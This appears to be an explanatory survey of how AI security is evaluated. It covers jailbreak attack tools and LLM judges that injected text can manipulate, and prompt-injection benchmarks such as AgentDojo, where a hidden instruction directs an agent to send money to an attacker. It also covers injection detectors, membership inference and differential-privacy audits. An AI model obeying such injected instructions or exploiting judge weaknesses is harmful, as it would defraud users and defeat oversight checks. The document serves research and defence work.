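It is also harder to solve, because an attack tool can't change a word by a small step in the direction of the gradient, as it can a pixel's brightness. There is also no formula for harm, so many tools instead maximise the probability that the answer begins with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people find stronger attacks than automatic tools do. The gap may have narrowed since, given the attacks that AI agents developed in *Claudini*.

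Weak attack tools also undermine the check in which a tester removes the size limit to see whether the search is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on language models already have no such limit and still often fail without a lot of human effort. A tester therefore cannot tell from a failed attack whether the model is robust or the tool is poor.

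Defences are also harder to develop for text than for images. For images, developers can train against the worst change within the limit, and sometimes prove that no change within it will succeed. For text, they mostly train on attacks they already know about and add filters.

Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. A tester has to judge free text and check that the defence leaves the model useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Providers also make tests difficult to repeat when they change their models without notice.

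Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing a behaviour altogether should be easier than labelling every photo correctly. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Another objection is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They accept this for typical attacks but maintain that protection against the worst ones has barely improved. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because if current tests cannot measure progress reliably, they cannot show that there has been little. The abstract's claim that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress is more defensible.

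### A language model in place of the oracle

Early tests searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a successful attack. Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that classifies whether an answer is harmful, given the request and the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion that testers care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks company policy. The judge only approximates this criterion, and nobody can measure how well until somebody writes the criterion down.

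Rando and colleagues describe three ways judges fail. Many judges still treat any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. If the assistant replied to the pistol question with a few vague sentences about metalwork, such a judge would count the attack as successful, even though the customer had learned nothing useful.

Judges are also open to attack because they read text that the attacker has influenced. In *AgentDojo*, a prompt-injection benchmark, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that an injected instruction strong enough to take over the model under test might also take over the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that judges remain vulnerable to such manipulation and that their robustness depends heavily on which model is used and how its instructions are worded.

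A judge can overstate how well a defence works when the defence contains a filter that resembles the judge. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 answers are harmful and the judge detects 13 of them. The engineers then install a filter based on the same model, which blocks those 13. The judge now detects no harmful answers, but the other seven still reach customers. A judge that makes different mistakes from the filter might have caught some of them.

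### Correcting the judge's success rate

A judge that is usually right can still give a very misleading total. Suppose an attack produces harmful content in 200 of 10,000 answers (2%), and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The judge then flags 670 answers as harmful, 490 of them wrongly.

| | Number of answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
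| Harmful | 200 | 180 |
| Harmless | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 670 |

The judge reports a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the answers it flags are harmless. In general, if *α* is the true success rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate is

p = sα + f(1 − α).

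Solving for *α* gives

α = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. With these error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. When a model rarely fails, most of the outputs the judge flags are false alarms, so if a new defence halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.85%.

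The formula requires the judge's error rates, which the engineers can estimate by having people label a sample of answers. Small errors in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the engineers estimated the false-positive rate at 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give a true rate of 3.1%, and if they estimated it at 7%, the result would be negative.

Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. If people label 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers to estimate the error rates in the example, a simplified calculation gives a range of roughly 0.3% to 3.7%. If they instead label 1,100 randomly chosen answers from the test and ignore the judge, the range is about 1.2% to 2.8%. With failures this rare, the judge saves work only if the engineers can reuse its error rates in later tests.

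Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge behaves the same way with every model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. A tester would conclude that the first system is safer, when the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

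The correction also becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close, because it divides by their difference. With *s* at 50% and *f* at 40%, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. If the judge flags nothing, the correction cannot help, because the formula gives zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge reported no defects although people had confirmed 23.

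### How judges compare with people

Small early checks of automated judges were encouraging. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 88% of 100 answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 95%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. One judge was a classifier trained for this task as part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The other three were small general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges. People labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column below, derived from Gao's other figures, gives the attack success rate each judge would have reported for the same answers.

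| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Flagged answers that were harmful | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

An attack could therefore look very effective or nearly useless depending on the judge. The three weaker results may partly reflect Gao's untuned instructions, and larger models would probably do better. The classifier had an advantage because its developers built this set of answers to validate it.

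The same classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). This study used 100 HarmBench requests, five kinds of attack and four open-weight models, and collected 6,642 human labels. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B to requests with no special wording, the classifier's accuracy was as low as 45%, compared with 90% in Gao's test. The researchers had balanced harmful and harmless answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The paper gives the average accuracy of its four judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

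These figures describe difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. A judge's accuracy over all answers would be higher. But a reported success rate counts the flagged answers, and people considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. The paper mistakenly gives 78% for this group. The labels also measured whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so the share of answers that could help someone do harm may be lower still.

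Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms, in which the judge flags a harmless answer as harmful. Best-of-N, for example, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any answer. With a false-positive rate of 5% and independent errors, 100 harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm 99.4% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful.

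That correction is simpler than the Rogan–Gladen formula but does not account for the harmful answers that the judge missed, so in the example with 10,000 answers it would give 1.8% instead of 2%. Using several judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis to Rando and colleagues, but they concentrate on remedies. They recommend that researchers study one kind of harm at a time and choose harms that a program can recognise. For example, a test could instruct a model to use slurs and search its answers for them. The success rate would then not depend on the choice of judge, and researchers would not have to combine copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score.

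They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists and can check each answer for the key. This resembles planting a known fault in a PHP program or an image classifier. If an attack tool fails to find the phrase, the failure shows a weakness in the tool, which an ordinary jailbreak test cannot reliably show.

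However, success on the simpler problem may not carry over to the real one. A tool that finds hidden phrases may be poor at persuading a model to give dangerous advice. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people found they could get past the safeguards of most leading models by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Real products also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

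They also propose measuring how much an attack raises the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure". This removes the need for a judge and gives the attack tool a number to optimise, but the text after the opening may be useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that answers did not consistently become more harmful as attacks progressed, which is a reason for caution about any such substitute.

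Rando and colleagues accept both research on exactly defined sub-problems and demonstrations on real products, if papers state their purpose. Exactly defined sub-problems are better for comparing methods, but a demonstration can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if the danger is obvious.

### Checking actions instead of words

Harmful actions by an agent are often easier to define than harmful text. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 tasks for the agent and 27 goals for the attacker. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security tests. In one test, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker.

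After each run, a short program inspects the simulated bank's records to see whether the money moved. Clever wording cannot change this program's result. A second program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, so an agent that avoids attacks by doing nothing scores poorly on usefulness. Researchers were still using AgentDojo's checks in October 2026, for instance in *Heads of Security* (2026). A version in the US government's data catalogue, *agentdojo inspect*, adds attacks that steal data on a large scale and attacks that run the attacker's code.

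A program that checks for harmful output detects only what its developers specified. *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes that AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required details. An agent that tries to send money to the attacker but enters the wrong account number passes the security test. The paper therefore also reports a looser measure that includes such attempts.

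A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons other than resistance to attacks. Under its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero in these tests, but the researchers found in the logs that it often put off financial tasks whose details were incomplete. They could learn little about its resistance until they told it to act without asking for clarification.

The checks themselves can be wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo tasks in which the hidden instruction replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. They also found a check that required a recipient to have exactly one new message, so it failed an agent that sent the right message and then a second one. After they corrected such errors, the share of tasks GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

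They found a more serious error in Agent Security Bench, a similar benchmark. The benchmark added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen it, then counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9%. An exact check gives the same result every time, but the result is useful only if the check measures the harm the tester wants to detect.

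If the marketplace's assistant can issue refunds, the engineers should check the payment records after each attack. Those records will not show whether the assistant gave a customer a false policy or dangerous advice. The engineers can compare a stated policy with the real one, but they still need a person or a judge to assess the answer to the pistol question.

### Why detectors look better on familiar attacks

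The engineers could also install a detector that flags hostile prompts before they reach the assistant. Detectors are easier to score than harmful answers because each test prompt comes with a label. However, the usual way of choosing test prompts makes detectors look better than they are.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors to recognize hostile prompts from the internal activity of language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random hostile prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

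A likely reason for the gap is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the datasets contained only hostile or only harmless prompts, so a detector could do well by learning, for instance, that text formatted like one company's old emails is always harmless. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets hardly changed the score, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap.

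A single score also does not show the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. In Fomin's tests, Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of the instructions hidden in other material and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Suppose 10 of the marketplace's 10,000 seller pages contain hidden instructions. At these rates, PromptGuard 2 would find about four of them and flag about 40 harmless pages, while the Deepset detector would probably find all ten and flag more than 8,000 harmless pages.

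*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes better practice from recent research, which is to set the detector's threshold at a low false-alarm rate, remove near-duplicate prompts, and test on datasets not used in training. For the marketplace, the harmless test pages should include ordinary seller pages that contain phrases such as "ignore the previous price".

Testers should also try a detector on new attacks and ordinary tasks. Defences that stop a fixed set of known attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on an agent to 0.0%, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

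## Privacy tests: finding out what a model reveals about its training data

Suppose the marketplace trains its assistant further on 20,000 past conversations between customers and support staff. Even if every answer it gives afterwards is correct and harmless, an outsider might be able to work out that a particular customer's complaint was among the 20,000. The engineers can test for this with membership inference.

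Testers use a weak attack that only tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model that resists this attack also resists the more serious attack of reconstructing the record. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) mentions other uses for the same test: detecting copyrighted text in training data, finding out whether a model has already trained on a benchmark's questions, and checking whether a developer has really removed data from a model.

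### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Most attacks give each record a score and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, which is low for a text if the model finds each next word easy to predict. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attack guesses that a record *x* is a member if

L(x) < τ,

where *τ* is the threshold. One threshold for all records works badly, because any model finds "thank you for your order" easy to predict, and a complaint full of misspelled street names may keep a high loss even after training. Stronger attacks adjust for how difficult each record is.

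The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Researchers used to summarise both in the AUC, here the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does. Because the AUC averages over all members, it can hide serious harm to a minority of customers. Suppose the assistant has memorised 400 of its 20,000 conversations so well that an attack identifies them with certainty, but the attack can only guess about the rest. The AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the TPR is about 2.1%, or 21 times the rate from guessing.

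A low FPR also matters because non-members usually far outnumber members. If the marketplace has a million customers and 20,000 of them are in the training data, an attack with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1% flags 4,000 members and 9,800 non-members, so 71% of the people it flags are not in the data. At an FPR of 0.1%, that share falls to about 20%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports this effect for one of the strongest attacks. On models that had not overfitted their training data, the attack's precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower when the share of members was realistic. The paper recommends using the attack to rank records by risk, not to identify a small set of members with certainty.

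### Members from before 2017, non-members from after 2023

To calculate these rates, a tester needs records whose membership is known. With a small classifier, the tester can split a dataset at random, train on one half and keep the other half as non-members. Outsiders cannot do this with a finished language model, so researchers have collected members and non-members after training, often from different periods.

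The test set WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues extracted the dates from each text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack found 43.2%. The rule never queries a language model, so its success is not evidence of what any model has memorised.

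They built such "blind baselines" for eight test sets and did better than the best published attack on all of them.

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
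| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |

The 94.7% comes from a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. For the research papers from all earlier months, the baseline labelled a paper "member" if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, and this produced no false positives. Even papers one month apart differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times more likely than February's to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a tag linked to a conference deadline.

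Careful matching did not solve the problem either. LAION-MI's developers translated the non-members' captions into English and chose those that were, on average, hard to distinguish from the members' captions. Das and colleagues could still recognise unusual members because some words, and even single characters, were much more common in members' captions.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the published attacks, since most of the blind classifiers were trained on labelled members and non-members, which loss-based attacks do not need. Three of the eight margins are also below one percentage point. But the evaluations fail even if a blind classifier only equals the attack, because the attack's success could then come from dates and vocabulary. The flawed evaluations also cannot show that the models keep their training data private.

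*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) compares the flaw to a familiar one in medicine. Splitting records at random is like a randomised trial, while collecting them afterwards is like an observational study, in which the treated patients may have differed from the others from the start. The paper gives the example of a procedure that ignores its training data and always outputs the same thing. This procedure cannot leak anything, but a test that compared books from before 2020 with books from after 2023 would still find that it leaks.

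Their remedy also comes from medicine. The tester estimates a propensity score, the probability that a record is a member given only its content:

π(x) = P(member | x).

The correction then discounts any success the attack could have had from this score alone. In a test on GPT-2-small, a small language model, with computer-generated text as non-members, the corrected measure of leakage was above zero. The method needs enough overlap between members and non-members. If every member is about an event before 2017 and no non-member is, the date alone separates the two groups, and no correction can recover how much information the model adds.

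Some models allow a clean split between members and non-members without any correction. Developers usually train a model on text in random order, so the text used before and after a given point in training comes from the same distribution. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to turn any model with public training data and saved intermediate versions into a test bed. The members are texts that an intermediate version has already been trained on, and the non-members are texts that come later in its training. The paper tests about six published attacks this way on two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The method does not help with most commercial models because companies rarely publish their training data.

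### Strong attacks with 128 reference models

With a sound split, many attacks on language models barely beat guessing, which could mean that the models leak little or that the attacks are weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models and ran LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, on a much larger scale than anyone had before (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

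LiRA uses reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the target but on different data. From a pool of 2*N* texts, each model gets a random *N*, so about half of the models have read any given text *x*. The attack then compares the target's loss on *x* with the losses in both groups:

Λ(x) = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x).

Suppose a complaint has a loss of about 2.1 in models that trained on it and about 2.4 in models that did not. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is well above 1 and the complaint was probably in its training data. The same loss on an easier text would not be evidence of membership, because models that never trained on that text would also predict it well.

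Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The table shows results for models trained in a single pass over the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for their size.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

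The attack beat guessing on every model but never reached 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, although they were when all sizes trained on the same 8.3 million texts. Repeating the training data made a bigger difference. A 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half of its data had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This matters for the marketplace because developers who adapt a model to a small set of conversations often go through it several times. However, Hayes and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their figures do not apply directly.

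The attack's results for individual texts were unreliable. For many members, the chance that the attack identified them correctly was close to one half, so a different random seed could reverse the result. Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, only 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. An author would have a weak case if they used such a result to accuse a developer of using a book.

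None of the 713 was at much risk of extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reproduce a training text. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the most exposed one, or roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt. This is compatible with the reasoning that resistance to membership inference rules out extraction, because that reasoning doesn't imply that a membership leak makes extraction possible. A developer who finds a membership leak still has to test for extraction.

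The largest model in the study had about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Training 128 reference copies of a leading commercial model would be prohibitively expensive, so customers and regulators cannot run this attack on one.

### Near-duplicates and the meaning of "member"

It can be unclear whether a text counts as part of the training data. Rando and colleagues point out that a model might be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* without having been trained on the book, because reviews and Wikipedia pages describe it. Large collections of web text also contain many copies and near-copies of the same passages.

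Suppose a customer's complaint is not among the 20,000 conversations, but a support agent pasted most of it into a conversation that is. A test that looks for exact matches labels the complaint a non-member. If the attack classifies it as a member, the test counts a false positive, even though the attack correctly detected that the model was trained on the customer's words. Such errors make the attack look less accurate than it is. The tester could instead count every near-copy as a member, but would have to decide how similar two texts must be, and the TPR and FPR would depend on that cut-off.

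Retraining the model without the complaint would be inconclusive, because the agent's copy would remain. Retraining a large language model is also too expensive.

### What differential privacy promises

Developers who control the training can make a promise that, unlike "produces no harmful content", has an exact definition. A training procedure *M* satisfies differential privacy with parameters *ε* and *δ* if

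Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for every set *S* of possible outputs. The output is the trained model, and the probabilities come from the randomness of training. Adding or removing one conversation can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance *δ*, often 1 in 100,000. The factor is 1.1 for an *ε* of 0.1, 2.7 for an *ε* of 1, and about 3,000 for an *ε* of 8.

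The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, it takes a random batch of records and computes how each one would change the model's parameters. It shrinks any change that exceeds a maximum length, sums the changes, and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. The noise hides the contribution of any single record, and a mathematical proof gives the value of *ε* for that amount of noise.

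The noise also makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos. The best accuracy was 60% at an *ε* of about 1, and exceeding 80% required an *ε* of about 8. Classifiers trained without privacy protection exceed 99%. Developers therefore tend to choose large values of *ε* and hope that the true leakage is much smaller than the proof allows.

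Differential privacy protects a single record, which may hold only part of a person's data. If one customer has ten conversations in the data, an *ε* of 1 per conversation guarantees only an *ε* of 10 for the customer (with *δ* at zero). Adding or removing all ten conversations could then change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to about 22,000.

### From an attack to a lower bound on epsilon

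A privacy audit tests such a promise by running a membership inference attack on it. The auditor picks one record and trains many models with it and many without it. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attack answers "member". The probability of landing in *S* is the TPR when the record was in the data and the FPR when it was not, so the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

and therefore

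ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

Here each trained model counts as one trial, whereas the tests on language models checked many records against a single model. Applying the same argument to the answer "non-member" gives ε ≥ ln[(1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)]. The auditor can use whichever bound is higher.

Suppose the marketplace claims an *ε* of 1 for its assistant, and an attack has a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%. If *δ* is negligible, *ε* must be at least ln 20, or about 3. If the claim were true, the TPR could be no higher than 2.7% at that FPR.

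But the auditor only has estimates of the two rates, so a few lucky guesses could inflate the ratio. To guard against this, auditors usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for each rate, then use the low end for the TPR and the high end for the FPR.

| Models trained with and without the record | True positives | False positives | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 20 | 1 | 0.8 |
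| 1,000 of each | 200 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 of each | 2,000 | 100 | 2.8 |

The audit can refute the claim with 1,000 models of each kind but not with 100, even though the measured rates are the same in every row.

### An audit that exposed a faulty implementation

Tramèr and colleagues used this method on Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD with public code. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an *ε* of 0.21 and a *δ* of 1 in 100,000. This result was about 30 times better than the state of the art.

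The auditors needed a record that a model would be likely to memorise. They gave 25 test images wrong labels, trained 1,000 models with each image, and kept the one easiest to detect. They put a checkerboard pattern in its corner to make it more distinctive. Next, they trained 2,000 models to choose the threshold, a loss of 2.64. They threw all these models away before the real test because reusing them would have biased the result towards finding a leak.

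For the real test, they trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The attack answered "member" for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. After a very cautious allowance for sampling error, the TPR was at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so

ε > ln(0.04491 / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79.

This was more than ten times the claimed value, and the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 1 in 10 billion. With an *ε* of 0.21, the attack could have answered "member" at most about 1.23 times as often with the image as without it, but the measured ratio was 28.

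The cause was a misplaced division by the batch size, 4,096. The program divided each record's contribution by this number before limiting the contribution's length, then divided by it again when calculating how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy implementations with very similar mistakes.

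About 1,000 of the 200,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, and training them would have taken roughly eight hours on one graphics processor. This was feasible only because the models were tiny and each trained in half a minute; nobody could train a large language model even 1,000 times for an audit.

### Auditing in one training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that tests many records in one training run instead of training the model many times. The auditor prepares a set of canaries, which are records planted so that the auditor can look for them later, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores the canaries, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the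 rest.

Differential privacy limits how many guesses can be right. Before training, the odds that a canary is included are even. The trained model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so (ignoring *δ*) the chance of a correct guess is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

The expected share of correct guesses is at most 73.1% for an *ε* of 1 and 98.2% for an *ε* of 4. The marketplace could write several thousand imaginary complaints and flip a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. If the engineers guessed on 1,000 and got 800 right, they could reject an *ε* of 1, because the expected number of correct guesses would then be at most 731, with a standard deviation of 14. The coin flips also remove the problem with WikiMIA, since included and excluded canaries cannot differ systematically in date or style.

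Steinke and colleagues planted 5,000 canaries in the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared the audit's result with the proven *ε*.

| Proven ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the audit | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76% at an *ε* of 8. These results come from a powerful auditor, who could observe every training step and plant artificial changes to the parameters instead of images. When the auditor could plant only images and see only the final model, the bounds were looser and depended heavily on the number of canaries, because a small set gave too little evidence and the model could not memorise a very large one. Adding ordinary training data weakened this version of the audit further.

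Part of the gap comes from the statistics, not from weak attacks. In an idealised example with a known *ε* of 4.38, the best possible result was 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510, which proved only that *ε* was at least 2.675. The bound must hold for any algorithm that satisfies the definition of differential privacy, including contrived ones in which many canaries leak together.

### One-run audits in 2025 and 2026

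Later work has narrowed this gap. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, argue that turning every score into a yes-or-no guess wastes information, because a score far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one just above it. A canary's score in DP-SGD is the sum of many small noisy contributions, so it approximately follows a bell curve. They fit one curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, and calculate *ε* from how far apart the curves are. At a proven *ε* of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for a refined guessing method and 3.3 for the original one.

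The higher bound depends on more assumptions. The auditor must observe every training step, and the ordinary records must have little effect on the part of the model that the canary's score measures. Agrawal and colleagues checked the second assumption in their experiments, but the stated confidence level would not hold for a model where it failed.

Researchers have also improved the canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that adjusts their pixels to make them easier to detect after training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) introduced another kind of optimised canary and compared both kinds with random and mislabelled images. At a proven *ε* of 10, both optimised kinds gave clearly higher bounds. At an *ε* of 1, all the canaries gave bounds close to zero, and the results varied a lot between runs.

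*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that, for some algorithms, a one-run audit may not give a tight result even with an unlimited number of canaries. An auditor who can run training hundreds of times still gets tighter results. Modi and colleagues report that audits of DP-SGD often come within about 30% of the proven *ε*, at least when the auditor has enough access. There is therefore little evidence that the proofs greatly overstate how much DP-SGD leaks.

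### Finding the faulty line

An audit that treats training as a sealed box can show that a privacy claim is false but not where the fault is. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look inside the program instead. Their tool works in four steps:

1. Run the program on a dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise.
2. Run it again with the same random numbers on a dataset that differs by one record, replacing the output of each noise step with the recorded one.
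3. Compare everything the program does between the noise steps. Any difference means that private data has bypassed the noise.
4. Compare the inputs to each noise step. If they differ by more than the program assumed when it chose the amount of noise, there is too little noise.

The tool found 13 privacy violations in an audit of 12 open-source libraries. One program limited extreme values but then calculated its result from the original data. Another added no noise under certain settings. A third ran two private calculations but counted the privacy loss from only one, so the true *ε* could be twice the reported one. The audit stopped at the first fault in each implementation, so there may be more.

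Step 4 would probably have caught the misplaced division in Backpropagation Clipping with one pair of runs. The tool needs so few runs because it controls the program's randomness, which a black-box auditor cannot do. It also needs a suitable pair of datasets, and it misses faults in code that neither run executes.

One of the 13 violations was in Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD. Opacus divides each noisy total by the expected batch size, which it calculates from the number of records. This breaks the promise if "differ by one record" means that a record is added or removed, because the number of records then changes and is itself private. If it means that one record replaces another, the number stays the same and dividing by it reveals nothing.

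Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found the same mismatch in several methods, whose privacy proofs leave out the division. They audited four implementations, three of them built on Opacus, and measured more leakage than the proofs allow. The leakage grew with the number of parameters. A rough calculation suggests this is because an observer who sees more parameters can estimate the noise level more precisely. When one record joins *N* others, the division reduces the noise by about 1 part in *N*. An observer who knows the other records and sees *n* parameters can estimate the noise level to within about 1 part in √(2*n*), so the extra record would start to show in a single training step when *n* reaches about *N*²/2. That is about 500,000 parameters with 1,000 records, and 1.25 billion with 50,000 records.

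The two papers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Cebere and colleagues treat it as a violation for small datasets, since the leakage shrinks as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee can be much weaker than claimed even for large ones. They audited only small datasets because tight audits of large ones take too much computation, so their claim about large datasets rests on mathematical analysis.

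### Why an audit cannot confirm a privacy claim

An audit gives a lower bound on the true *ε* and a proof gives an upper bound:

ε from the audit ≤ true ε ≤ ε from the proof.

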